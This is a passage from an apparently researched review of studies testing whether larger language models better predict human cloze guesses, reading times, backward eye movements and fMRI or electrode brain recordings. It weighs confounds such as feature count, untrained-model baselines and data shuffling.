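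Larger models can match cloze answers better and reading times worse because the two comparisons use different words. Jacobs and Grobol's comparison includes only words that people supplied, while a reading corpus includes many words that nobody would guess. If 75% of people complete a sentence with "hive", a large model that gives the word a probability of 25% is closer to people than a small model that gives it 15%. A rare name that the large model predicts easily but nobody supplies has no effect on the cloze comparison, but it can make the model's fit to reading times worse.

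People also have more time to think about a cloze answer than about each word they read. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that cloze answers depend more on meaning and the wider context, while reading may depend more on nearby words and on what the eyes can see.

GPT-2 Small predicted four of the six reading measures in *Clozing the Gap* better than people's cloze answers did, so a perfect match to those answers would not be enough either. To find out why, the researchers altered GPT-2's predictions in several ways, such as estimating its probabilities from a sample of its answers no larger than the human sample. They found evidence that GPT-2's advantage comes from its finer-grained probabilities, its ability to distinguish words with similar meanings, and its estimates for rare words. A model can become better at predicting common cloze answers without improving in any of these ways.

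The benefit of size for predicting guesses may not extend to texts that require specialist knowledge. Jacobs and Grobol used short sentence beginnings, nearly all between 7 and 10 words, that psycholinguists wrote for experiments. Oh and Linzen give a contrasting example from a text in which the next word is the surname of the astronomer Carrington. Llama 3 gave high probabilities to astronomers' names, including the correct one, and Oh and Linzen present this as knowledge that the average person lacks. On such texts, a larger model could get better at predicting the next word but worse at predicting what people would guess.

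## Do the internal states of larger models predict brain activity better?

Up to a few billion parameters, the internal states of larger models usually predict brain activity better than those of smaller ones. Researchers have found this with fMRI and with electrodes on the brain's surface, both in people reading and in people listening. They disagree about whether the gains continue above that size. The gains are mostly modest, and some may arise because larger models supply more predictors.

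### From 125 million to 30 billion parameters

Most encoding studies before 2023 used GPT-2 or models of similar size. Antonello and colleagues tested whether larger models predict brain activity better, using six OPT models from 125M to 175B parameters and brain scans of three people listening to podcasts. The brain score of each model's best layer rose roughly with the logarithm of parameter count up to 30B, where it was about 15% higher than for the 125M model.

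A straight line fitted to the results rises by 4.4% for each tenfold increase in size, or only about 10% from 125M to 30B parameters. The line is presumably flatter because it includes the 66B and 175B models, which did no better than the 30B one. Antonello and colleagues attribute this plateau to a shortage of brain data. With four delays, the 30B model has 28,672 predictors and the 66B model has 36,864, but the regression had only about 33,000 time points to estimate their weights from.

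The amount of brain data mattered far more than the size of the model. Fitting the regression on ten times as many stories raised the 125M model's score by 122%. The amount of text a model is trained on may matter too. The best model from Meta's LLaMA family scored about 5% higher than the best OPT model, a slightly larger gain than a tenfold increase in size would bring. Antonello and colleagues suspect this is because LLaMA was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion.

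They also found an artefact that could have distorted these scores. In some voxels, the signal drifts during about the first minute of a scan. A model's internal states reflect how much text has come before, so a regression can use them to detect the start of a scan and predict the drift. This inflated scores by up to 20%, mostly in areas that process basic features of speech. They therefore left out the first 100 seconds of each test story.

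Speech models gave a similar result. Whisper, a speech-recognition system that takes in sound instead of a transcript, predicted brain activity about 32% better for each tenfold increase in size from 8M to 637M parameters. That percentage overstates the benefit, because the smallest Whisper models are much smaller than any OPT model and start from a lower score.

### Where in the brain size matters

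Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024), in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, tested 28 models from eight families, from GPT-2 Small to a 14.2B Qwen model. They used fMRI scans of 49 English speakers who listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* for about an hour and a half, and averaged the scans across listeners to save computing time. In the quarter of voxels where listeners' responses agreed most, the mean correlation between predicted and measured brain activity rose almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count (r = 0.95).

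Model size made the most difference in the left angular gyrus, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex, and less in the temporal and frontal areas best known for language. Earlier research links the first three areas to meaning and to following a story, although none of them handles only language. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier infer that larger models mainly get better at handling meaning and context, but they acknowledge that where brain activity occurs is uncertain evidence of what the brain is doing.

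The researchers also compared the two hemispheres. The left hemisphere is dominant for language in about 90% of healthy people, yet the maps from most early encoding studies were almost symmetrical, as was the map for GPT-2 Small. As models grew, their scores rose more on the left than on the right, and the gap increased steadily with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.89), even after the researchers allowed for the left hemisphere's more reliable signal. Among untrained models, the gap did not grow with size.

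The growing gap between the hemispheres is more informative than a higher score alone, because a larger number of predictors would not obviously favour the left hemisphere. The larger models' maps also better match what neurologists have long known from patients with brain damage. The evidence from individuals is weaker, since the researchers analysed only five of the 49 listeners separately, and the gap over the whole brain grew significantly in three of them.

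In a follow-up, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) traced the gap through the training of one 7B model, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. The gap appeared abruptly, when the model began to give grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones and to generate well-formed text. It did not track the model's progress in arithmetic, school science or everyday reasoning. They found the same pattern with two Pythia models, and with French and Chinese listeners.

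The link with grammar can be consistent with their earlier suggestion that larger models mainly get better at handling meaning. That suggestion was about where the score rises most with model size, while the link with grammar is about when the score becomes higher on the left side than on the right during training. A model's score could rise on both sides of the brain because it handles meaning better, and rise further on the left because it handles grammar better.

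### Electrodes on the brain's surface

*Scale matters* (Hong et al., 2024) repeated the size comparison with surface-electrode recordings (ECoG) from epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The study used 160 language-responsive electrodes in eight patients and fitted a separate regression for each electrode at many time points, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after. It tested 20 models from four families, with 82M to 70B parameters. Again, the fit rose with the logarithm of model size.

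A closer analysis compared four GPT-Neo models (125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 20B parameters) trained on the same collection of text, to separate the effect of size from that of training data. Each of the three larger models predicted brain activity significantly better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes. The largest model was significantly better than the smallest in four of five language regions. The exception was the temporal pole, which had only six electrodes.

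*NeuroBabyLM* (2026) compares more model sizes under the same kind of control, using brain recordings from seven people listening to stories. Its Pythia models range from 14M to 6.9B parameters, and their fit to the brain signal improved with every increase in size. However, even the best models in the study, the 33B and 65B LLaMA models, explained only 3.7% of the variance in the signal, before correcting for noise.

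The best-fitting layer also changed with model size. In small models it tended to be about three quarters of the way through the network, but in the 20B model it was in the first quarter for most electrodes. Hong and colleagues suggest that early and middle layers build a general representation of the text, while later layers specialize in predicting the next token. Larger models seem to need no more layers for the first stage than smaller ones do, so that stage takes up a smaller share of the network.

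This helps explain how a larger model can fit brain activity better while its surprisals, which come from the last layer, fit reading times worse.

### Looking back at earlier words

The studies so far used the vectors that a model computes for each word. A transformer's internal state also includes its attention weights. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier word a weight that determines how much that word contributes to the current word's vector. Nastase (2025), in *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, compares this to looking back at the text, which readers do in about 15 to 25% of their eye movements.

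In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's attention weights predict where readers look back. Native English speakers read five short science articles in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time, while a camera tracked their eyes. Eye movements were usable for 51 people and scans for 50. The researchers compared 14 models: GPT-2 in four sizes (124M to 1.5B), LLaMA in four (7B to 65B), and six instruction-tuned models of 7B or 13B.

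One participant looked at the words in "Could humans live on Mars some day?" in this order: humans, humans, Could, humans, on, Mars, on, some, some, day. The sentence's seven words form 21 pairs of a word and an earlier word. This reader looked back twice, from "humans" to "Could" and from "Mars" to "on", so those two pairs each get a count of 1 and the other 19 get 0. All 148 sentences together contain 7,388 such pairs. For each layer of a model, the regression predicts a reader's 7,388 counts from the weights that the layer's attention heads give to the same pairs. Before fitting it, the researchers removed some simple patterns that all the models share, such as giving a lot of weight to the previous word.

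Within the LLaMA family, larger models predicted the backward eye movements better. The four GPT-2 models all did worse than LLaMA and did not differ from one another. Gao and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 models may be too close in size to show a difference. That explanation is unconvincing if the fit depends on the logarithm of size, as they argue, because the GPT-2 models span a 12-fold range in size and the LLaMA models only a 9-fold range.

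*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same articles, scored models relative to how well the average of a group of readers predicts each of its members. For native speakers, GPT-2 Large reached 35% of that standard, LLaMA 7B reached 53% and LLaMA 13B reached 56%. Size may not be the main reason for the largest gain, from GPT-2 Large to LLaMA 7B, because LLaMA trained on over 100 times as much text as GPT-2. Every model came closer to people reading English as a second language than to native speakers. LLaMA 7B, for instance, reached 62% for second-language readers.

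Gao and colleagues added up the fMRI signal in each voxel at the moments when the reader's eyes moved back from one particular word to another. They predicted these sums from the attention weights and tested the predictions on sentences left out of the fitting. The table shows the number of points on the cortical surface where each larger model's predictions were significantly better than those of the next smaller one.

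| Models compared | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large and LLaMA 7B | 1,133 | 517 |
| LLaMA 7B and 13B | 1,096 | 622 |
| LLaMA 13B and 30B | 69 (borderline, p = 0.051) | None |
| LLaMA 30B and 65B | 1,734 | 650 |

The researchers report consistent improvement with no sign of diminishing returns, but going from 13B to 30B brought almost no improvement. When they left the simple patterns in the attention weights, the improvement from 7B to 13B was no longer significant either. The scan data also partly depend on the eye movements. If a reader never looked back from one word to another, there is no signal to add up for that pair, so a model that predicts where people look back should automatically predict some of the pattern in these sums.

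A second dataset supports the effect of size. While people listened to a 20-minute Chinese audiobook, the attention weights of the 70B Llama 3 model predicted their brain activity better than those of the 8B model.

### Instruction tuning made little difference

Six of the 14 models were instruction-tuned, including Alpaca (LLaMA further trained on 52,000 instructions and responses) and Vicuna (LLaMA further trained on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT). Neither Alpaca nor Vicuna predicted eye movements or brain activity significantly better or worse than the original LLaMA of the same size. Instruction tuning also made no significant difference for Llama 3 on the Chinese audiobook.

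However, adding an instruction such as "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before a sentence changed the attention weights within the sentence much more in the tuned models than in the originals. On plain sentences, most tuned models' attention weights stayed close to the originals'. Ordinary reading may therefore be a poor test of what tuning adds.

Gao and colleagues also used scans of people answering questions about the Chinese audiobook, a task closer to following instructions. The tuned 8B model scored slightly lower than the original (0.211 against 0.219), and the tuned 70B model scored slightly higher (0.259 against 0.243). Other studies of instruction tuning have had mixed results.

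The comparison also shows that a model can fit brain activity better without predicting the next word better. The supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (2025) lists each model's average error in predicting the next word of the test sentences, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B and 13B have almost equal errors, at 4.88 and 4.87, yet the 13B model fitted the scans better. Alpaca 7B fitted them about as well as LLaMA 7B, although its error was 5.38, slightly worse than GPT-2 Large's 5.27. In this study, fit was more closely related to model size than to prediction error. This may be partly because larger LLaMA models have more attention heads, and hence more predictors.

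### Where readers look and how long they stay

Larger models predict backward eye movements better but fit reading times worse on most English corpora. These findings are compatible because the two tests measure different things. Oh and Schuler used the model's surprisal to predict how long people spent reading each word. Gao and colleagues used the model's attention weights to predict how often people looked back from one word to another.

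A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. If a reader pauses at the name "Tupelo" and then moves on, a large model's surprisal will probably underestimate the pause, but the attention test doesn't count it because the reader never looked back. A model's attention weights might also correctly link a pronoun to the name it refers to without indicating how long anyone will look at the pronoun.

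The attention test is also more flexible than a surprisal regression, because it can combine the weights from 12 to 64 heads in whatever proportions best fit each reader's data.

De Varda and Marelli found that larger multilingual models did better on measures that include returning to a word, which is consistent with the attention result. But Oh and Schuler found that larger models fitted go-past durations worse, and those also include time spent looking back. The effect of size seems to depend on whether the test measures where the eyes went or how much time passed.

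### Where the gains level off

The clearest evidence of an early plateau comes from *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026). The study tested models with 1B to 14B parameters, from three recent families, on fMRI scans of nine people listening to stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. Each score was divided by an estimate of the noise ceiling. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the 3B and 14B models had the same average score, which was 0.073 higher than the 1.5B model's, a statistically significant difference. The 7B model scored slightly lower than the 3B model. The other two families showed much the same pattern, as did Qwen 2.5 when the same people read the stories instead.

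Model size mattered most in the angular gyrus and in areas along the midline of the brain, including the medial prefrontal cortex. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found the strongest effects in much the same areas, in different people listening to a different story.

The studies differ widely in where they find that the gains stop.

| Study | Recordings | Largest model | Where the gains stop |
|---|---|---|---|
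| Oota and colleagues | fMRI, 9 listeners | 14B | About 3B |
| Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier | fMRI, 49 listeners | 14.2B | No significant trend above 3B |
| Hong and colleagues | Surface electrodes, 8 patients | 70B | About 7B |
| Antonello and colleagues | fMRI, 3 listeners | 175B | About 30B |
| Gao and colleagues | fMRI, 50 readers | 65B | Still rising at 65B |

The amount of brain data could explain some of the differences. If the plateau occurs because there is too little data to estimate so many regression weights, it should appear at smaller model sizes when the dataset is smaller. Oota and colleagues fitted their regressions on 3,737 time points, about a ninth as many as Antonello and colleagues used. However, Antonello and colleagues report that larger models tended to do better even with as little as an hour of data.

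Short texts could also hide a real advantage of large models. Hong and colleagues point out that the largest models learn rare language patterns, which may not occur often enough in a 30-minute podcast to affect the score. One reviewer of their study thought the results looked more like a decline above 13B parameters than a plateau.

Context length is another possible reason. Oota and colleagues gave their models only the previous 20 words, while Antonello and colleagues gave theirs up to 512 tokens. Large models make more use of distant text, so a short context may remove part of their advantage. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues gave their models one sentence at a time and still found gains up to 65 billion parameters.

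Parameter count may also become a worse guide to a model's quality as the range of models widens. For example, the 13B OPT model is worse at language tasks than the newer 7B Mistral model. Among the ten models above 3B that Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier tested, the fit to brain activity had no significant correlation with size (r = 0.30), but it did correlate with perplexity (r = −0.86) and with the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (r = 0.83). These correlations compare models from different families, so they don't show what happens when models within one family get larger.

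*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared model sizes within families and also found no systematic gain between about 7B and 14B parameters. It used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. The comparison is limited because it used only each model's last layer, and earlier layers usually fit brain activity better.

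### Compressed models

Researchers can also alter a model after training without changing its design. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory. Pruning replaces the weights closest to zero with zero. Oota and colleagues applied three kinds of quantization and three levels of pruning to the 3B Qwen model.

| Version of the 3B model | Score relative to the noise ceiling |
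|---|---|
| Original | 0.924 |
| Quantized with AWQ | 0.933 |
| Quantized with SmoothQuant | 0.930 |
| Quantized with GPTQ | 0.910 |
| 10% of weights pruned | 0.910 |
| 25% of weights pruned | 0.908 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 0.907 |

The paper identifies GPTQ as the only quantization method that consistently harms the fit. But the harm is small, and for this model it is no greater than the harm from pruning 10% of the weights, which the paper classifies as preserving the fit.

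Pruning the 3B model by setting half its weights to zero left it with roughly as many working weights as the 1.5B model, but lowered its score by only 0.017, much less than the 0.073 that separates the two original models. The number of working weights therefore can't explain why the 3B model fits better. A pruned model keeps its layers, the width of its vectors and most of what it learned in training. However, pruning half the weights of the 1.5B model clearly reduced its score.

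It also matters which weights are removed. Cui and colleagues set about 1% of the weights in each of their models to zero, choosing those that contributed most to predicting text in all three languages. This cut the correlation with brain activity by 60% on average. It also ruined the models' ability to predict text, with the perplexity of one 7B model rising from under 7 to over 3 million.

Milder damage had less consistent effects. Some of the compressed models that Oota and colleagues tested got worse at grammar and at following the links between sentences, but their fit to brain activity hardly changed. Their 1B models did about as well as larger models on many language tests but fitted brain activity worse. A model's score on language tests therefore doesn't reliably predict its brain score, even though the two scores rise together across a wide range of models.

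### The ALBERT models

In the ALBERT family, which is designed to use few parameters, the smallest model fitted the brain data better than the largest. *When smaller language models align better with the brain* (Yu and Li, 2025) tested four sizes of ALBERT on fMRI scans of 52 people from the same reading experiment that Gao and colleagues used. The scores below are average correlations.

| ALBERT model | Parameters | Whole cortex | Language areas |
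|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12M | 0.085 | 0.092 |
| Large | 18M | 0.086 | 0.091 |
| Xlarge | 60M | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| Xxlarge | 235M | 0.082 | 0.087 |

ALBERT's base model did significantly better than its xxlarge model, which has nearly 20 times as many parameters, both over the whole cortex (p = 0.042) and in the language areas (p = 0.024). But the differences are small, and the 60M model did worst, so the scores don't fall steadily with size. Parameter count also means something different for ALBERT, because a 12-layer model stores one layer's weights and uses them 12 times.

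The two studies of these readers reached opposite conclusions about model size, but they used different internal states. Yu and Li predicted the scans from the models' vectors. Gao and colleagues used attention weights instead of vectors because people don't read the words of a sentence strictly in order. The model sizes in the two studies also barely overlap. All the ALBERT models are smaller than GPT-2 Medium, while Gao and colleagues found gains between GPT-2 and LLaMA and among LLaMA models of 7B or more.

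## Do larger models still match the brain better when the number of features is held equal?

Larger models lose much of their advantage in predicting brain activity when researchers control for the number of features each model supplies. One such study found that training adds less to the fit as models grow, another found that size no longer made a difference, and a third found that larger models still predicted better. All three controls have weaknesses, so the extra features probably explain part of the advantage, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

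### How random features can help

An encoding model is a regression that gives each number, or feature, in a language model's vector its own weight. GPT-2 Small has 768 features per word and OPT 66B has 9,216, so the regression has twelve times as many weights to fit to the human data when it uses the larger model.

Features that were pure noise would help only on the data the researchers fitted. On new data they would do harm, because their weights would reflect chance. If an ordinary regression has p normally distributed noise features and n data points, its expected squared error on new data is

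error = σ² × (1 + p / (n − p − 1))

where σ² is the variance that no feature can explain. With 10,000 data points, 768 noise features raise the error by about 8%, and 5,120 more than double it.

An untrained language model's weights are random numbers, but the same weights process every word, so its vectors still depend on the text. The word "dog" starts from the same random vector each time it appears, and later layers add information about the words around it. A regression can barely tell words apart when each vector has five numbers, but with 5,000 it can fit a separate reading time to almost every word in a short text. Engineers use this effect in "liquid state machines", which train a single layer on the output of a large untrained network.

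The issue affects an influential early study, *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf and colleagues, 2021), which compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL did best, and on one dataset it explained all the variance the noise ceiling allowed, as recounted in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better, which Schrimpf and colleagues interpreted as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. But the better models were often larger and had wider vectors, and untrained transformers also did surprisingly well.

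### Trained models and their untrained twins

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, tested whether larger models' extra features could produce the effect of model size. They used three sets of reading times and two sets of fMRI scans. One set of scans came from 78 people listening to the Natural Stories, and the other, the Pereira data, came from people reading short passages one sentence at a time.

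The researchers first fitted regressions to the last-layer vectors of 16 GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models and correlated the predictions with held-out data. Larger models did better on three of the five datasets. They then repeated the test with untrained and fully trained versions of eight Pythia models, from 70M to 12B parameters. Even among the untrained models, larger ones did better on four datasets.

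Finally, they measured what training adds. For each model size, they fitted a regression to predict the human data from the untrained model's vectors, and subtracted its predictions from the data. They then fitted a second regression to predict the remainder from the trained model's vectors, and correlated its predictions with the actual remainder on held-out data.

The table shows how fit changed as models grew. "No trend" means that the change was not statistically significant.

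| Human data | Trained GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT | Untrained Pythia | Trained Pythia | Trained Pythia after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced | Better | Better | Better | Worse |
| Dundee, go-past | Worse | Better | No trend | Worse |
| Provo, go-past | Better | Better | Better | Worse |
| Natural Stories, fMRI | No trend | No trend | Worse | Worse |
| Pereira, fMRI | Better | Better | Better | No trend |

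After the subtraction, larger models did significantly worse on four of the five datasets. Lin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of larger models comes mainly from the number of features, and that larger models may be less like human readers.

The fMRI evidence for a reversal is weaker than this count suggests. Larger models had no advantage on the Natural Stories scans even before subtraction. They did have one on the Pereira scans, but subtraction only removed it and did not significantly reverse it.

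### What an untrained model predicts

Untrained models can predict brain activity because brain recordings partly reflect simple properties of the text and the experiment. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) examined these properties in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, using the same three datasets as Schrimpf and colleagues.

The way researchers split the data can inflate a model's score. Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled the sentences before splitting them, so sentences from one passage could appear in both the fitted data and the test data. Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other for reasons unrelated to language. A model can therefore score well just by giving neighbouring sentences similar vectors.

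Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no words. The features recorded only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were near it. When the researchers shuffled the data, so that sentences from the same passage could be in both the fitted data and the test data, these features predicted the Pereira scans better than GPT-2 XL did. When they kept whole passages together, so that no test passage was in the fitted data, the features could not predict the scans, by design. GPT-2 XL still could, but it explained only 3% to 4% of the variance in brain activity.

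They then asked how much of GPT-2 XL's success simpler features could explain, using the formula

share explained = 1 − (R² of both − R² of simple features) / R² of language model

R² is the proportion of variance explained on held-out data. Suppose the language model explains 4.0% of the variance, the simple features 3.0%, and both together 3.5%. The combined score can be lower than the language model's alone because adding features can hurt prediction on new data. The language model adds 0.5 percentage points to what the simple features explain, so the simple features account for 1 − 0.5/4.0, or 88%, of what the language model explains.

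On the two Pereira experiments, with whole passages held out, the results were as follows.

| Simple features | GPT-2 XL | Share explained, first experiment | Share explained, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | Untrained | 98% | 100% |
| Sentence length and position | Trained | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus one fixed vector per word | Trained | 81% | 90% |

An untrained network can reveal a sentence's length because its middle layers give each token's vector a slightly positive average, which accumulates when researchers add up the sentence's token vectors. The network also adds a random but fixed vector for each position in the text, so sentences at the same position in different passages get similar vectors.

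The later study by Hadidi and colleagues, from the same group, tested more models. With shuffled data, models that predicted the next word better often fitted brain activity better. With unshuffled data and the best way of combining each model's token vectors, this relationship was no longer significant among the 34 models that use context. The ranking of these models on one dataset also did not predict their ranking on another.

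These findings don't discredit every study of model size. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 encoding studies that used other datasets and found shuffled data in only one. They also note that studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that predict the next word better also fit the brain better. *Open reviews* (2025), a commentary on the website of Samuel Nastase, who worked on the surface-electrode study *Scale matters*, likewise describes the shuffling as a misstep in one line of papers.

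### Is the subtraction fair to large models?

Subtracting an untrained model's predictions measures what training adds, not whether a larger model fits better. Suppose a small model explains 2% of the variance before training and 6% after, while a large one explains 7% before and 9% after. The large model fits better, but the small one would score higher after the subtraction, because training added four percentage points to it and only two to the large one.

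Removing the untrained model's 7% is reasonable if it comes from sentence length and position, and the results for untrained GPT-2 XL suggest that on brain data it mostly does. For reading times, a wide untrained model can probably also tell words apart well enough to capture the effects of their length and frequency, which surprisal studies already include in the baseline. But the amount removed grows with the width of the vectors. Subtracting the score of one fixed set of simple features from every model's score would treat all sizes alike.

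A wide untrained model may also leave nothing for the trained model to predict. An ordinary regression with at least as many independent features as data points can fit those points exactly. In the Pereira data, Lin and colleagues fitted each regression to roughly 195 or 308 sentences, while the Pythia models have between 512 and 5,120 features. Even the smallest untrained model could fit the brain responses to all of those sentences exactly, leaving no remaining variation for the trained model's regression to learn from. The lack of a trend on these scans is therefore hard to interpret.

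The Provo reading times have a milder version of the same problem. The tens of thousands of data points come from 84 people reading the same 2,746 words, and a model gives a word the same vector whoever reads it. The two largest Pythia models have more features than Provo has words, so even their untrained versions could in principle match every word's average reading time. That would leave only differences between readers, which no word vector can predict. The smallest models have too few features to do this.

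The objection is weaker for the Dundee corpus, which has about ten words for every feature of the largest model. Larger trained models added less there too (p < 0.001), so overfitting alone is unlikely to explain the reversal on reading times.

Lin and colleagues also used only the last layer of each model. Since earlier layers usually fit brain activity better, especially in larger models, this choice could hide a real advantage of size.

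### The same number of features from every model

A more direct control is to take the same number of features from each model. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Language to Cognition*, using a method borrowed from neuroscience. Neuroscientists find language areas in the brain by looking for places that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words. The researchers looked for units (individual numbers in a model's vectors) that also responded more strongly to sentences, and selected a fixed number of them from every model.

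They tested eight Pythia models, from 14M to 6.9B parameters, at 34 checkpoints each, on four sets of fMRI scans and one set of surface-electrode recordings. They fitted regressions that penalized large weights and tested the predictions on stories or topics held out from fitting. Among the fully trained models, the average score fell from the 1B model to the 6.9B one. Selecting more units from every model raised the scores slightly but hardly changed the ranking. They conclude that model size does not reliably predict the fit to brain activity when the number of features is held equal.

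This control avoids the main problem with the subtraction, because no model can leave less to predict than another. However, a fixed number of units is a smaller fraction of a larger model, so if a large model spreads the same information over more units, the selection will miss more of it. The units that respond most strongly to sentences may also duplicate one another, and they may not be the ones that carry the most information about a sentence's meaning.

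The average score also depends heavily on a few datasets. Each score is a correlation divided by an estimate of the noise ceiling, and the estimates are very low for some datasets (0.086 for one of the Pereira experiments). For SmolLM2-360M, a model outside the Pythia family, the final scores were 1.05 on the Pereira data, 0.82 on the electrode recordings and 0.63 on a set of isolated sentences, but only 0.13 and 0.05 on the two datasets of people listening to stories. A score above 1 suggests that the ceiling estimate is too low. The average is therefore weak evidence of how size affects the fit during long stories, where other researchers have found the benefit of larger models.

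Training had similar effects at every size. For about the first 128 million tokens, the models fitted brain activity no better than untrained ones. The fit then rose sharply until around 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly constant up to 300 billion. SmolLM2-360M also showed no clear improvement between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens, and its average fit stayed between 0.47 and 0.54. As a check, the researchers used three of the Pythia models to predict activity in an early visual area. That fit remained largely unchanged throughout training, so training doesn't improve the fit to every brain signal.

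The brain scores rose as the models learned grammar. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared these scores with two tests of grammatical knowledge and six tests of world knowledge and reasoning. The grammar scores also rose early and levelled off, while scores on the other tests kept improving, so the grammar scores tracked the brain scores significantly better. This agrees with Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's finding that the left hemisphere's advantage appears when a model learns grammar. The evidence is only suggestive, because anything else that a model learned early and then stopped improving at would track the brain scores just as well.

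The same study found a change at about 2 billion training tokens, where the fit to reading times peaks. Up to that point, checkpoints with better brain scores also had lower perplexity and surprisals that correlated better with self-paced reading times. Both relationships then weakened, and in the larger models brain scores became negatively correlated with the fit to reading times.

Untrained Pythia models reached about half the score of trained ones, even when whole topics were held out. To find out why, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared six kinds of small untrained network, taking 128 units from each. Networks that combined information from several words, even just by averaging the word vectors, did better than networks that used only the last word. Transformers that added a fixed vector for each position did better than those that encoded position by rotating the vectors. The researchers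 attribute the untrained models' success to their ability to combine words in context.

The analysis by Hadidi and colleagues suggests that untrained models predict brain activity largely through simple features of the text. Position and word rate (how many words fall within each recording) accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT-2 XL could predict on three datasets that AlKhamissi and colleagues also used. A network that combines several words can encode how many there were, and one with a fixed vector for each position can encode where they came. Neither ability would mean that the network processes language as the brain does.

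### One number per word

Using surprisal keeps the number of features equal, because every model gives one value per word. Lin and Schuler (2026), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, used surprisal from 17 GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models, ranging from 124M to 66B parameters, to predict the Natural Stories and Pereira scans. An earlier study of the Natural Stories scans found no trend with model size, but it tested only a few models.

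For the Natural Stories scans, the researchers spread each word's surprisal over the following seconds to match the slow blood response. The regression also included word length and position in the sentence. Larger models predicted held-out scans significantly worse than smaller ones (p < 0.01). They also did worse on the Pereira scans (p < 0.05), where the researchers used the surprisal of each sentence's last word to predict the response to the whole sentence.

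At reviewers' request, Lin and Schuler repeated the analysis with the scans averaged across participants and one data point per sentence. Larger models still did significantly worse on the Natural Stories scans. The trend on the Pereira scans was in the same direction but no longer significant. In any case, the last word's surprisal is a crude summary of a sentence that stayed on the screen for four seconds.

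Another weakness is that neither regression included word frequency, which small models' surprisals may partly reflect. Lin and Schuler suspect, but did not test, that larger models fit the scans worse for the same reason they fit reading times worse, which is that they predict rare words too well.

These results complicate the contrast between brain responses and reading times, because larger models' surprisals fit one brain response, the N400, better but fit another, these fMRI scans, worse. This is consistent with the suggestion that continuous text and experimental sentences give different results, but the difference could also arise because fMRI and EEG measure different things.

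The surprisal results are compatible with the studies in which larger models' vectors predict brain activity better, because surprisal leaves out most of what a model's internal states contain.

### Replies from studies that favour larger models

Most of the studies that found an advantage for larger models already had some protection against overfitting. They used ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimize

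sum of squared errors + α × sum of squared weights

The larger α is, the more the regression shrinks its weights towards zero. Researchers choose α by testing several values on data set aside for this. If thousands of features are mostly noise, a high α limits how much they distort the predictions.

In their reanalysis, Hadidi and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL predicted better with ridge regression than with ordinary regression. Ordinary regression can therefore put wide models at a disadvantage on new data, and its results may understate how well large models do.

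Ridge regression and held-out tests stop a regression from gaining by fitting noise. But a wide network's random but consistent responses to words can still improve its predictions, because they carry over to new text. Only a comparison with fewer features or with untrained models can control for this.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the number of features equal in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, the final version of *Scale matters*. They reduced every model's vectors to 50 numbers each with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and used an ordinary regression to predict the electrode recordings from those numbers. The fit still rose with the logarithm of model size, although every model did considerably worse than with its full vectors.

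This is the best evidence that the advantage of larger models does not depend entirely on having more features. But as one reviewer of *Scale matters* noted, reducing the features to 50 numbers lowered the larger models' scores more, so the extra features do seem to contribute. Hong and colleagues reply that PCA keeps the directions that vary most, which aren't necessarily the most useful for predicting brain activity, whereas ridge regression can use all of them.

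Another concern is that Hong and colleagues ran PCA separately on the fitted data and the test data, to keep information from leaking between the two. Researchers usually find the directions in the fitted data and apply the same ones to the test data. With separate directions, the first of the 50 numbers may not mean the same thing in both sets, so the regression's weights may not suit the test data. This could lower scores for every model, and it makes the size of the remaining advantage uncertain.

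They also compared trained and untrained versions of the smallest GPT-Neo model, and training clearly helped at every layer. But they didn't do this for the 20B model, so the comparison can't show how much of the larger model's advantage would exist before training.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found that the left hemisphere's advantage grows with model size only in trained models, which gives Hong and colleagues some independent support. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that correlations between language models and fMRI responses persist when the number of features is reduced. This answers the broader worry that the correlations come from having too many features, but it doesn't show that larger models still match the brain better than smaller ones.

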